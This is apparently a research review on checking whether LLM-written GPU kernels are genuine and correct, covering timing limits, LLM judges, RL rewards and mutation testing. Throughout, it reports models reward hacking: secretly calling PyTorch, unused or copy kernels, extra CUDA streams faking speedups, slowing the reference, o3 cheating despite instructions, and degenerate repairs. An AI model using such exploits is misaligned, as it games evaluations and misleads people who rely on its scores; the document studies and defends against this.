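For other operations, arithmetic sets the minimum time. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's bf16 matrix multiplication needs at least 0.138 milliseconds, of which memory traffic alone would require only about 0.03. The lab advises looking closely even at kernels that only approach the minimum, since most well-optimized kernels take longer.

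A time below the limit is strong evidence of a problem, but it can have legitimate causes. The data may still have been in the cache, or the kernel may have used a valid algebraic shortcut that needs fewer operations. NVIDIA's tool computes the limits only from tensor shapes, so it doesn't account for matrices that are mostly zeros or contain repeated values. Lin and colleagues therefore treat a time below the limit as a reason to inspect both the kernel and the limit.

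A time above the limit is only weak evidence that a kernel is genuine. Lin and colleagues found that a kernel can be 10 times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than 10 times as long as the limit, so a fake kernel could be much faster than PyTorch without going below it. An agent that knew the limit could even write a fake kernel with a plausible time. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, keep the limits in a file that the agents cannot see while they write the kernels.

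### Quiet calls to an existing library

A program can produce the right answer in an accurately measured time without containing a useful kernel. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists several examples that appeared during reinforcement learning. Some programs called PyTorch's operation. Others passed PyTorch's result through a custom kernel that copied it unchanged, ran a kernel and ignored its output, or defined a kernel and never called it.

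Yang and colleagues measured the effect on a benchmark built from Alibaba's production workloads. Qwen3.7-Max passed the correctness test in 84.8% of cases, but much of this apparent success came from PyTorch code. Its adoption rate for FlyDSL, the kernel language it was supposed to use, was only 43.8%.

Comparing outputs cannot detect a submission that calls a library instead of implementing the kernel, because its outputs are correct. This is no problem for a company that wants a faster model, if the library is the best choice. But in a benchmark of kernel-writing skill, the score no longer measures that skill, and training rewards the model for avoiding the task. A profiler can list the kernels that actually ran, and a scan of the source code can find many of the library calls. Some submissions to SOL-ExecBench embedded precompiled machine code as text, which makes a scan ineffective.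 *CANN Bench* sends such submissions to manual review.

### Searching for loopholes automatically

Zhong and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to harden KernelBench's checker automatically. One copy of the model attacked the checker, and another patched each hole the first one found. A patch was meant to be kept only if a legitimate solution still passed. Patches were shared across tasks, so one made for one task also protected the others.

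To test the hardening, the researchers collected 15 exploits from public reports and had the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro carry them out on a matrix multiplication task. Of 133 attempts, 62% succeeded before hardening and none succeeded afterwards. The success rate of attacks without hints fell from 76% to zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 61% to zero for Claude Opus 4.7.

The zeros are not conclusive. An attack counted as successful only if its speedup was at least 12, so an exploit that yielded a false speedup of 5 would not appear in the figures. The researchers also generated the attacks once and replayed the same programs against each version of the checker, so the attackers could not adapt. The attacking model was still finding new exploits when the hardening run stopped after 14 rounds.

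The final patched checker also rejected every legitimate kernel, because it blocked the standard PyTorch function for compiling custom CUDA code. Nobody noticed during the run, since the legitimate solution used to test the patches was the PyTorch reference, which never calls that function. After the researchers had a model relax two of the defences, 98% of Gemini's legitimate kernels and 92% of Opus's passed, and the attack rate stayed at zero.

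Earlier, in the fifth round, the same relaxation had made the checker vulnerable again. The strict version passed 5% of the hinted attacks and no honest kernels, while the relaxed version passed 41% of the attacks and 98% of the honest kernels. A hardened harness therefore needs to be tested on varied, honest kernels that must pass, as well as on exploits that must fail.

### How often models try

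The rate of reward hacking depends on the task and on what the model can see. In 2025, METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, which tests general software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research tasks, implying a rate of at least 30%. METR suggests that this may be because the models could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though the tasks were also harder. Zhong and colleagues' results fit the first explanation. On two occasions, attackers that could read the checker's code found the trick of slowing the reference, while none of the 49 attempts without access found it.

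Asking o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. METR tested versions of one RE-Bench task with added instructions, such as to solve it in the intended way, and o3 still planned to cheat in most of the 20 runs of each version. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, it answered no every time.

METR found these runs by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another model read the transcripts. On an older set of RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two methods together found five cases, but only two were found by both. Inspecting only high scores would have missed two cases, so a harness that investigates only impossible speedups will miss some too.

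The problem persists in later models. In June 2026, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more often than any other publicly available model it had tested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. These were not specifically kernel tasks. METR (2026) also warns that a sharp drop in visible cheating by future models could mean they have learned to evade detection.

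## Code inspection, language-model judges and checks used in training

Comparing outputs can't reveal that a program calls a forbidden library, but reading the source code will. Checkers either use a rule-based scan to find such calls or have a language model read the whole program and predict whether it is correct, faulty or a shortcut.

### Scans and replays

Zang and colleagues combine a scan with two checks that run the code. Their benchmark, published in July 2026, asks for Triton kernels and intercepts shortcuts in three layers:

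1. A scan parses the program into a syntax tree, in which every function call is a separate node. It rejects programs that call PyTorch's native operators, import vLLM or use ctypes, a Python module that can load compiled libraries. It also looks for code that builds such calls at run time.
2. A replay runs the program normally and saves the output. It then replaces the Triton kernel with a function that does nothing and runs the program again. If the output stays the same, the kernel contributed nothing to it.
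3. On NVIDIA GPUs, a profiler confirms that a Triton kernel actually ran.

The layers caught 13 shortcuts when six models had one attempt at each of 210 tasks, and 30 when the models had up to five attempts. Based on the published pass rates, these were about 4% and 6% of the kernels that had passed the numerical tests. Of the 30 shortcuts, 29 were in kernels meant to replace standard PyTorch operators, which a program can easily call directly. The counts are split only by model, so they don't show how much each layer adds.

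Two of the published examples show why one layer isn't enough. In the first, a program for a ranking loss defined a Triton kernel but got its answer from a PyTorch operator. Both the scan and the replay detect this. In the second, a program for the Huber loss did the elementwise part in Triton and left the final average to PyTorch. The replay can't detect this, because removing the kernel changes the output, but the scan finds the PyTorch call.

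A scan finds nothing in a kernel that calls no library and does no work. It would pass the kernel that writes zeros for a very long softmax, and a kernel that writes nothing and leaves the reference's old answer in its output memory. It would also pass GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut, which contains only ordinary code. A replay would catch the ReLU shortcut without any new inputs, since the program returns its input whether or not the kernel works. It could miss the softmax kernel, because removing that kernel would change the output from zeros to whatever was in memory.

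The replay needs fresh memory too. If the second run's output is placed in a block that still holds the first run's output, a kernel that did compute the result will appear unused. Filling free memory with NaNs before the second run prevents this.

### Language models that predict errors

Sakana AI's rebuilt system, described in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, uses language models to screen kernels before they reach a GPU. Compiling a kernel takes at least a minute, and a GPU can test only a limited number of kernels. The system therefore first runs three language-model verifiers, each of which predicts whether a kernel has one type of error. Another model wrote the verifiers' prompts and revised them using summaries of the verifiers' mistakes.

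The verifiers were right 82% of the time about compilation errors, 80% about memory errors and 73% about numerical errors. This order is unsurprising, because a compilation error is visible in the code, while a numerical error often depends on the input values and on how rounding builds up.

These figures are rough. The researchers tuned each verifier's prompt and measured its accuracy on the same 30 kernels, half of them faulty, so guessing would score 50%. With only 30 kernels, a measured accuracy of 73% has a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 86%. Accuracy could also be lower on kernels that weren't used for tuning. The researchers report that performance held up on about 20 unseen kernels, but that is too few to rule out a drop.

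In each round of the search, the system generated eight kernels and sent the four with the most favourable votes from the verifiers to the GPU. This raised the share of valid kernels for forward passes from 55–70% to 80–85%. The verifiers were especially good at removing kernels that would not compile, but the compiler would have rejected these anyway, so the verifiers mostly save time. There is little evidence here that they catch faults the tests miss.

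A wrong prediction does little harm in this role, because the tests still determine whether a kernel is accepted. The same accuracy would be poor for a final verdict. Suppose 50 of 1,000 kernels are wrong and a verifier is right 73% of the time about both correct and incorrect kernels. It would flag about 37 of the wrong kernels and 257 of the correct ones, so about seven out of eight flags would be false alarms.

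### The audit of 453 fast kernels

Zhang and colleagues used language models to judge kernels that had already passed their tests. They collected 453 kernels, from five of their seven models, that passed on all four input distributions and beat PyTorch even with TF32 switched on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were each given the reference, the kernel's source code, and its measured speed and memory use. They separately labeled each kernel as legitimate, as one of three kinds of hack, or as uncertain.

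| | GPT-5.5 flagged it | GPT-5.5 did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged it | 6 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not | 34 | 405 |

Human reviewers examined the six kernels that both models had flagged. They confirmed that four were hacks and cleared the other two, whose loops were fixed to the task's dimensions.

The two judges gave the same verdict on 91% of the kernels, mainly because both cleared nearly all of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.18, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

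Counting only the shared flags limits false alarms but also discards real findings. Claude alone flagged eight kernels, which Zhang and colleagues describe as incorrect algebraic simplifications of transposed convolutions whose errors happened to stay within the tolerance. By that description, all eight are wrong, twice the number of confirmed hacks.

The 34 kernels that only GPT-5.5 flagged mostly differ from the reference in how they handle NaNs and other edge cases. Zhang and colleagues call these arguable and don't count them. But one of the four hacks they upheld, the cumulative product that stops at zero, also gives wrong results only when a NaN or an infinity follows the zero in its row. I can't see a principled reason to count that kernel but not many of the 34.

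The two judges also flagged that kernel for different reasons. GPT-5.5 named the right condition, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly wrote that the kernel would fail on ordinary inputs of 1 or more.

### How far to trust a judge

The judges' error rate is unknown. Zhang and colleagues report no manual review of the 405 kernels that both models cleared, so the four confirmed hacks (0.9%) give only a minimum for the true rate. They nevertheless take the low number as a sign that their hidden tests catch the vast majority of exploits that depend on the input distribution. Both judges had also written some of the kernels under review. They flagged their own work, three kernels by GPT-5.5 and one by Claude Sonnet 4.6, but they could still have been lenient in other cases.

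Measuring the error rate would take little work. If reviewers read 100 of the 405 cleared kernels, chosen at random, and found no faults, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the cleared kernels, or roughly 12, are faulty. Giving the judges some kernels with known faults would show how many they miss.

Judges can find problems that tests miss. Kimi K2.6's hinge loss kernel passed tests on all four input distributions because random targets hide its mistake, but both judges found it by reading the line that picks the target. A judge can also notice signs of intent, such as a branch for exactly the benchmark's shape, or comments like those in which o3 described its own exploit. But comments can also mislead, and a model could learn to write reassuring ones, so it would be sensible to judge the code both with and without them.

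A good compromise is to test each flagged problem before accepting it. Zhang and colleagues suggest having a language model read each kernel, identify a likely failure and write an input that should trigger it. Running the kernel on that input would confirm the hinge loss bug and would have shown that Claude's explanation for the cumulative product was wrong. This doesn't work for a program that quietly calls a library, since no input produces a wrong answer, but a replay or a profiler can provide evidence of the call.

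### When the checker supplies the reward

A rare exploit in a benchmark distorts one score, but reinforcement learning can turn an exploit that first appears by luck into the model's usual behaviour, because training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write CUDA kernels. An incorrect kernel scores 0, and a correct one scores

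0.3 + (PyTorch's time) / (kernel's time)

The training method, GRPO, compares 16 answers to the same task. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training then makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

Suppose eight of the 16 answers fail, seven are correct and exactly as fast as PyTorch, and one is the ReLU shortcut with its 374x speedup.

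| Answer | Number | Score | Result after comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | 8 | 0 | −0.26 |
| Correct, as fast as PyTorch | 7 | 1.3 | −0.25 |
| ReLU shortcut | 1 | 374.3 | +3.87 |

The shortcut would win the comparison and also cause training to discourage the seven correct kernels almost as strongly as the eight failures.

A cap on the speedup limits this damage. *TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts any speedup above 2 as 2 and subtracts the average without dividing by the standard deviation. For the same answers, the speed part of its reward would give the failures −0.56, the correct kernels +0.44 and the shortcut +1.44. The shortcut still does best, but training now favours the correct kernels over the failures. *TritonRL* introduced the cap to keep training stable, and it seems a simple precaution for anyone who rewards speed.

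### What models learned to exploit

Baronio and colleagues describe reward hacking as prevalent in their training. The model sometimes copied the reference implementation instead of writing a kernel. They responded with strict rules, applied before the correctness test, that require the new code to use only inline CUDA. A smaller model with seven billion parameters hacked the reward and failed to learn. A weak model rarely writes a correct kernel, so a shortcut may be its only way to get a reward.

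The same team also tried giving partial credit for code that compiled or ran. The model then produced kernels that compiled but weren't necessarily correct, so they dropped the idea. With the final method, the share of test tasks with at least one correct kernel rose from 56% to 82%, and the average speedup from 0.53 to 1.10. These gains come from the whole training method, so they don't isolate the effect of the rules.

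Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, found that their model had learned to create extra CUDA streams, which made the timer report an entirely artificial 18-fold speedup. They warn that detecting such behaviour often takes careful human inspection. Their prompts include restrictions meant to prevent reward hacking, and they test each kernel on 1,000 random inputs because they found five insufficient. More inputs don't help catch the timing exploit, because its outputs were correct. They may not help much with correctness either, since other researchers found few extra failures when they drew more inputs from the same distribution.

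Wrongly accepted kernels can also affect CUDA-L1's training in two other ways. In an earlier stage, the model trains directly on its own kernels that passed the checks, including any wrong ones. During reinforcement learning, each prompt includes two earlier kernels with their scores. Kernels with high scores are more likely to be selected, so an undetected exploit with a false 18-fold speedup would be among the most likely to appear.

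The final model's average speedup on KernelBench was 3.12 and its median 1.42, so a few very fast kernels account for much of the average. Some of these are legitimate. For example, one task multiplies a diagonal matrix by a full one, and CUDA-L1's kernel was 64 times as fast because it only scales each row. A reward that rejected every large speedup would therefore penalize some of the best kernels.

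Faults can also come from the examples a model sees before reinforcement learning starts. The kernels that Shah and Shrestha audited came from the examples released with Dr. Kernel, another Triton model trained by reinforcement learning, and most of them failed at least one gate. Woo and colleagues found a similar problem in KernelBook, a dataset of PyTorch modules and matching Triton code. In one example, an existing library does the whole convolution and the Triton kernel only adds the bias.

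### TritonRL's pass rates with and without the extra checks

TritonRL is an eight-billion-parameter model that Woo and colleagues trained to avoid such shortcuts. During training, the model earns a reward only when its program passes the usual comparison on five random inputs and two further checks. The first confirms that the program contains a Triton kernel. The second, the functionality check, uses a scan for PyTorch calls and a language-model judge, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to test whether that kernel performs the main computation.

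The functionality check targets programs like one for three-dimensional convolution that left the convolution to PyTorch and used Triton only to add a bias. The layer had no bias by default, so the Triton kernel did not run.

The next table shows the share of KernelBench tasks for which a model produced at least one correct kernel in ten attempts. These models are now old, but the differences between columns are still informative.

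| Model | Level 1, with functionality check | Level 1, without | Level 2, with functionality check | Level 2, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton | 57% | 87% | 1% | 94% |
| TritonRL, examples from DeepSeek-R1 | 78% | 81% | 23% | 77% |
| TritonRL, examples from GPT-OSS 120B | 76% | 78% | 23% | 30% |
| Claude 3.7 | 63% | 73% | 14% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69% | 74% | 14% | 79% |

AutoTriton, an earlier model whose training rewarded correct outputs and valid Triton syntax, appears to solve almost all level 2 tasks but actually solves 1% of them. Woo and colleagues also tested the model that AutoTriton was trained from. That model produced at least one valid program, meaning one that passed both further checks, on 49% of level 2 tasks, compared with 11% for AutoTriton. This is the clearest sign in the data that training with a weak checker can raise a model's score while making it worse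 at the actual task.

The evidence that TritonRL's stricter reward fixes the problem is weaker. Woo and colleagues point out that the model's pass rate rises by at most three percentage points without the functionality check, but this is true only of level 1. On level 2, the version that learned from DeepSeek-R1's examples has a gap of 54 points. The gap was the same before reinforcement learning (13% with the check, 67% without), so the stricter reward did not reduce it, perhaps because the training used only level 1 tasks. For the version that learned from GPT-OSS 120B, the gap fell from 12 points to seven. Most of the difference between the two versions therefore comes from the examples they imitated. Isolating the effect of the functionality check would require training the same model on the same examples with and without the check.

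The level 2 figures also overstate how much the general-purpose models cheat. The prompt allowed them to replace some PyTorch operators and leave others unchanged, but the judge's instructions forbid leaving any of the core computation to PyTorch. A model that wrote a good kernel for half of a fused sequence and kept PyTorch's matrix multiplication had followed the prompt, but the judge was supposed to reject its solution. The instructions also count poor use of the GPU's parallelism as cheating, although that makes a kernel slow rather than incorrect.

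Woo and colleagues give no error rate for the judge. This omission matters more here than in an audit because the same judge supplied part of TritonRL's reward and then graded its final test. If the model learned to write shortcuts that this judge fails to detect, the test would count them as correct. A different judge, or a replay like the one Zang and colleagues use, would give a more independent result.

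### Repairs that abandon the optimisation

A model can also satisfy a checker by replacing a fast kernel that fails its test with simple, slow code, which is often the easiest repair. Li, Fazzini and colleagues (2026) call this "repair by degeneration" in *CUDA Beaver*. They note that earlier projects, including Dr. Kernel, had mentioned the behaviour without measuring its effect.

The benchmark, from May 2026, has 213 repair tasks. Each starts with a language-model-written kernel that actually failed, along with the error messages and the test. The model being tested may edit one file and has five attempts. By default, a repair counts only if the result is correct and runs at least 0.7 times as fast as a reference implementation.

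The results depend heavily on that speed requirement. GPT-5.4 repaired 55.5% of the kernels with no speed requirement, but 15.5% when a repair had to be 1.5 times as fast as the reference. MiniMax-M2.7, the weakest of the seven models, fell from 13.5% to 5.0%.

Li, Fazzini and colleagues caution that this drop alone doesn't prove degeneration, because the references may be hard to beat. They looked at repairs that succeeded only on the second attempt or later, and found that about a third were slower than the reference, ranging from 9.1% to 56.2% across the models. They compared these repairs with each model's first-attempt successes and argued that this rules out other explanations. But the process stops at the first success, so the two groups contain different tasks, and the tasks that needed more attempts were probably harder. Some of the broken kernels might also have been slow even if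 they had worked. A more direct test would compare the source code before and after each repair to check whether the repaired kernel still uses the Tensor Cores, shared memory or fused steps of the original.

A training reward for correctness alone gives a model no reason to keep the fast structure. Kevin's formula also rewards speed. A correct kernel scores 0.4 at a tenth of PyTorch's speed and 1.3 if it matches PyTorch, so a model loses most of its reward if its kernel degenerates. But the same speed term also raised the reward for the ReLU shortcut to 374.3.

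## Measuring how many faults a test catches

A checker that catches ten known bugs may still miss whole classes of bug that nobody tried. Mutation analysis, which software testers have used since the 1970s, measures a checker on thousands of faults. The tester makes copies of a correct program, each with one small fault, and runs the checker on these copies, called mutants. The checker's score is the share of mutants it catches.

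Du and colleagues applied this method to KernelBench in September 2026. Their main result is that the standard check misses 16.9% of detectable faults. The meaning of that number depends heavily on how they chose the faults.

### From 10,303 mutants to 7,384 faults

The researchers built their collection of faults in four steps:

1. They had a language model write a plain CUDA kernel for each of 188 tasks from levels 1 and 2, and kept only kernels that matched the PyTorch reference. They could not use PyTorch's own kernels, because much of the work happens in NVIDIA libraries whose source code is closed.
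2. A program searched each kernel for certain patterns and rewrote every match by a fixed rule. One rule turns a plus into a minus, for example, and another deletes a barrier. Each match produced one mutant, for a total of 10,303.
3. They removed 1,594 mutants that did not compile and 456 that duplicated another mutant or were equivalent to the original. This left 8,253.
4. For each remaining mutant, they looked for an input on which the mutant fails and the original kernel passes. They found one for 7,384 mutants.

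Only those 7,384 count towards a checker's score. Some of the other 869 are probably not faults. If a mutant only changes which block does which independent piece of work, the output stays the same. Others may be real faults that comparing outputs cannot reveal, such as a write past the end of a tensor into unused memory. Requiring the original kernel to pass also rules out inputs so large that rounding alone makes a correct kernel fail.

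Compiling this many kernels is a practical obstacle. PyTorch's usual method takes about 200 seconds per kernel, or 24 days for all the mutants. NVIDIA's runtime compiler needs 84 milliseconds, which brings the total down to about 14 minutes. (Du and colleagues call this a 500-fold reduction, but their own figures give about 2,400.)

### What the standard check misses

The standard check here uses five random draws of each task's own inputs, with both tolerances set to 0.01. It caught 6,136 faults and missed 1,248. The table divides them into six families, and its third column is calculated from the published percentages.

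| Family | Faults counted | Missed (approx.) | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3,349 | 291 | 8.7% |
| Indexing | 749 | 108 | 14.4% |
| Semantic | 858 | 128 | 14.9% |
| Boundary | 1,735 | 397 | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation | 400 | 111 | 27.8% |
| Precision | 271 | 213 | 78.6% |

Most arithmetic faults damage every output. One mutant computes a variance from delta + delta instead of delta · delta, where delta is an input's difference from the mean. These differences add up to zero, so the variance is almost zero. With inputs between 0 and 1, the normalised outputs are about 90 times too large. The faults that tests miss tend to affect a small quantity. If a kernel subtracts 0.00001 from the variance instead of adding it, the output changes by only 0.012%. The fault becomes obvious when the variance is below 0.00001, because the kernel then takes the square root of a negative number.

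**Indexing and semantic faults.** Semantic faults change what the kernel computes. For example, a kernel that finds the largest number in a row may start from 0 instead of minus infinity, which gives a wrong answer only if the whole row is negative. Indexing faults can also affect only a few inputs. One mutant reads the wrong element only for the last candidate in a search for the maximum, and random tests usually miss this because the maximum is rarely last.

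One boundary mutant averages an 11 × 11 window of an image but leaves out the last of the 121 values. With inputs between 0 and 1, the error is at most 1/121, or about 0.008, which is within the 0.015 or so that the tolerance rule allows for an average of 0.5. A very large value in the last position would expose the omission.

Three rules that skip the first or last step of a loop produced 200 of the roughly 397 boundary misses. Du and colleagues attribute the boundary misses to KernelBench's convenient shapes, which leave no partly filled blocks, but that can't be the main reason for these 200, because a loop's first and last steps run at any shape. At least half of the missed boundary faults therefore resemble the one in the averaging kernel, where the lost term is too small to exceed the tolerance.

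Two rules produced nearly all the faults in the synchronisation family. One deletes a barrier, and the other replaces it with one that makes only the 32 threads within a warp wait for each other. In a matrix multiplication, threads load a tile of numbers into shared memory, use it and load the next one. Without a barrier between using one tile and loading the next, a fast thread can overwrite numbers that a slower thread still needs.

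Random inputs help hide this fault because their tiles are statistically similar. If a thread takes 32 of its 4,096 products from the wrong tile and the inputs are between 0 and 1, the output typically changes by about 2, which is within the rule's tolerance of about 10. A matrix whose tiles alternate between large and small numbers would make the change much larger.

One rule, which rounds a result to fp16 before storing it, accounts for 183 of the 271 precision faults and 169 of the 213 that the check misses. Without that rule, the check misses about half of the remaining precision faults, compared with 78.6% of the full set.

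According to Du and colleagues, tests miss precision faults because the errors fall within the tolerance. But a fault counts only if some valid input exposes it. Rounding to fp16 changes a number by at most 0.05% in the format's normal range, far less than the permitted 1%. The check can detect the rounding if the number is above 65,504 and overflows, or if a later step magnifies the error. KernelBench's inputs evidently seldom cause either. Much of the 78.6% therefore probably reflects a lack of inputs that overflow fp16.

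### How firm is the 16.9%?

The miss rate depends on how hard the researchers searched for inputs that expose faults. Late in the project, inputs written by a language model exposed 431 mutants that had survived all earlier tests. The standard check missed all 431. Without them, the miss rate would have been 11.8%. If the 869 mutants that no input exposed were all real faults, the rate would be 25.7%.

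The rate also depends on how often each rule matches. Arithmetic faults make up 45% of the total because kernels contain many plus and multiplication signs. If the six families had equal weight, the rate would be about 28%. The rate also varies by task: the check misses about 10% of the faults in the median task, but 40% to 73% in the worst tasks, which are mostly reductions and transposed convolutions.

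The 16.9% applies to KernelBench's original tolerance. The later fp32 setting of 0.0001 should catch more faults, though Du and colleagues did not test it. In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, that setting lowered the share of accepted kernels from 93.7% to 84.6%, but some of the additional kernels it rejected may have been correct.

Some of the paper's counts are inconsistent. The main text gives 124 rules and the appendix gives 120, and a drafting note to reconcile them was left in. The number of tasks is 188 in one place and 189 in another, and the family table adds up to 7,362 faults instead of 7,384. These differences hardly affect the miss rate.

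A more serious limit is that the mutated kernels are simple. They don't use Tensor Cores or load one tile while computing on another, so the rules can't create faults in that kind of code. To check whether the collection resembles real mistakes, Du and colleagues had a model write optimised kernels for 60 tasks. Three were incorrect: one did not compile, one crashed on an unguarded memory access, and one returned wrong values from a fused matrix multiplication and normalisation. The last two resemble faults in the collection, but two bugs are too few to show that the collection is representative. All the tests ran on one type of GPU, the H100, and timing faults in particular may behave differently on other GPUs.

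A second study, by Li and colleagues, gives partial support. They mutated 90 CUDA kernels that an earlier check had accepted and established that 616 of the mutants were real faults. A test with five random draws of the inputs, at a tolerance of 0.01, missed 77 of these, or 12.5%. Another 450 mutants remained unresolved, and if all of them were faults, the miss rate would be 49%.

Tests again missed faults in numerical behaviour most often (10 of 23). But they missed similar shares of indexing, boundary and barrier faults (11%) and arithmetic faults (12%), so the wide gap between these groups in the first study may come from its particular kernels and rules.

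The two studies also define a fault differently. Du and colleagues compare the mutant with the PyTorch reference, while Li and colleagues compare surviving mutants with the original kernel. Two kernels can each be within tolerance of the reference but not of each other. If the reference is 1, outputs of 1.019 and 0.981 both pass, but they differ by 0.038, almost twice the tolerance.

### Auditing improved checkers

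Researchers can use a fixed set of faults to compare checkers and see which changes helped. Du and colleagues tested the stricter checker by Zhang and colleagues, which uses hidden inputs made by scaling the standard inputs in four ways and lowers the fp32 tolerance to 0.001. It caught 8.5 percentage points more faults than the standard check. The hidden inputs accounted for 4.0 points of that gain and the tighter tolerance for 4.5.

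Multiplying the inputs by a constant doesn't change the relative error of many faults. For example, multiplying them by three triples both the answer and the error in the averaging kernel that drops one of 121 values. With a tolerance of 0.001, however, the rule permits an error of only 0.0015 for an average of 0.5, and the typical error is about 0.004.

The split between inputs and tolerance depends partly on the order of the calculation, because either change can catch some of the faults, and those are credited to whichever change comes first. The gain from the tolerance is also relative to the original 0.01. A tolerance of 0.001 is looser than KernelBench's later setting of 0.0001, so it would be no improvement on that setting.

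The audit's results for fuzzing are less reliable. A reconstruction of the fuzzer caught 86.2% of the faults, but it used much larger inputs than the original and also rejected correct kernels 107 times. Du and colleagues write that no code is available for the original, although *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* links to public repositories.

They had already made a similar mistake with the checker by Zhang and colleagues. An early version of the audit rejected correct kernels because it multiplied normally distributed inputs by 10,000 instead of 3. They report this as a warning about unchecked inputs. The earlier mistake also makes it more likely that the 107 false rejections come from the reconstruction.

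Budanaz and colleagues test a tolerance on its own, which takes less work than mutating kernels. They leave the kernel unchanged and corrupt its correct output in 17 ways. Their tolerance accepted at most 2.1% of the corrupted outputs in one group of experiments and 7.0% in another. Adding a check on the output as a whole reduced the 7.0% to at most 3.2%. This method can't show whether the test inputs would trigger a fault.

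### Two well-chosen inputs

Du and colleagues made a large table showing which inputs caught which faults, with a row for each fault and a column for each input. They then used the table to choose a small set of inputs for each task, first picking the input that caught the most faults, then the one that caught the most of the remaining faults, and so on.

| Faults scored | 1 input | 2 inputs | 3 inputs | 5 inputs | 5 standard draws |
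|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 87.1% | 98.0% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 83.1% |
| Held-out half | 84.5% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 96.6% | 82.9% |

The median task needed two inputs to catch all its faults, and no task needed more than six. Two are often enough because an ordinary random tensor catches most faults in arithmetic and indexing, while a targeted input, such as a row with a very large value at the end, catches faults that affect only one place.

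The scores in the first row are inflated because a fault is counted only if some input in the table catches it, so the score has to reach 100% with enough inputs. For the second row, the researchers chose inputs using half of each task's faults and scored them on the other half. Two inputs scored 94.8%, which is strong evidence that the inputs also catch faults that weren't used to choose them. But both halves come from the same kernels and the same rules, so a new kernel for the same task could contain faults that the inputs miss.

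In a harder version, Li and colleagues held out whole tasks. For each fault, they listed the inputs that had exposed the same type of fault in other tasks. For 48 of 75 faults that five random draws had missed, the list included an input known to expose the fault. A single list of eight inputs for all types of fault did about as well, with 51. The comparison is uncertain because many results were missing from the records and the researchers did not rerun the recommended tests.

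Both studies suggest that varied inputs help more than extra random draws. Of the 77 faults that initially escaped detection in the study by Li and colleagues, deliberately structured inputs exposed 69, while further random inputs exposed only five.

### What a test generator needs to know

Du and colleagues tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol could devise targeted inputs when given different amounts of information. The inputs had to catch 1,154 mutants, from 30 tasks, that had survived the standard check.

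| Information given to the model | Mutants caught |
|---|---|
| None (the reconstructed fuzzer, without a model) | 21.6% |
| A warning that tests may miss subtle bugs | 42.9% |
| The fault families and safe input sizes | 61.0% |
| The changed lines of code in ten mutants | 57.3% |

The researchers think this happened because the model wrote inputs for the ten mutants it could see and neglected the rest. A description of a family, such as "the last element of a reduction goes missing", applies to many mutants. It is also easier to reuse, because a tester can describe the families for a new kernel without creating mutants.

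This explanation is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The model produced more sets of tests per task when it knew the fault families than in the other two conditions. Du and colleagues concede that the extra sets inflate the lead over the simple warning, but maintain that they don't affect the ranking. The lead over the version with the changed lines is only 3.7 points, which the extra sets could easily account for.

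All 60 test sets written after the simple warning were valid. When the model was given the safe input sizes, about 6% of its test sets made a correct kernel fail because the inputs were too large. A tester therefore still has to run a correct kernel on every new input.

### Faults hidden in whole networks

A checker can detect a fault in an early layer of a network only if the fault affects the final output. Du and colleagues planted faults in 48 of the 50 networks in KernelBench's level 3, which chain together up to 140 kernels. Of the 12,361 distinct faulty versions, or mutants, 43.0% survived the standard check, compared with 25.7% of mutants of single operations.

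These figures include mutants that no input has exposed, some of which may be harmless. Among faults with a known exposing input, the standard check missed similar shares in networks (17.3%) and single operations (16.9%). But the search for exposing inputs was less thorough in the networks, so 17.3% is probably too low.

The differences between networks are much larger:

| Network | Mutants that survived |
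|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 90% |
| SqueezeNet | 90% |
| LSTM stacks | 77–87% |
| 17-layer MLP (a chain of fully connected layers) | 82% |
| SwinMLP | 14% |
| ResNet-18 | 11% |

The median network had a survival rate of 25.7%, so deep, uniform networks account for the higher overall rate. Depth alone does not explain this, since SwinMLP has 71 kernels in sequence and ResNet-18 has 51, and both repeatedly normalise their intermediate results. The position of the fault matters less, with 44% to 49% of mutants surviving in the first half of a network and 39% in the last quarter.

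A test can miss a fault because the network shrinks the error before it reaches the output. KernelBench's networks are untrained, and PyTorch gives a new layer small random weights. By a rough calculation, these weights shrink a small error by a factor of about 2.4 per layer in a chain of fully connected layers with ReLU. After 16 layers, the error is about 1.7 million times smaller, and the output consists almost entirely of constants that the last few layers add. Normalisation prevents this by rescaling the numbers to a normal size.

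Zhang and colleagues saw a sign of the same problem when they searched for tasks with constant answers. On standard inputs, the search also flagged several deep level 3 networks because their outputs did not change between random seeds. Trained weights, or weights that keep the signal's size steady, would probably make these tasks much easier to check.

Another solution is to compare intermediate results, as *MKEvolve* does. In its example of an attention block, a tolerance of 0.001 on the final output rejected every correct result, while 0.01 missed two of five planted bugs. The method works only if the kernel makes its intermediate results available, but a fused kernel is fast partly because it never writes them to memory.

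### Tasks that no checker can judge

Du and colleagues left out the two level 3 networks whose fp32 references differ from fp64 by more than the benchmark's tolerance. No kernel written for these networks had passed the researchers' comparison with the reference.

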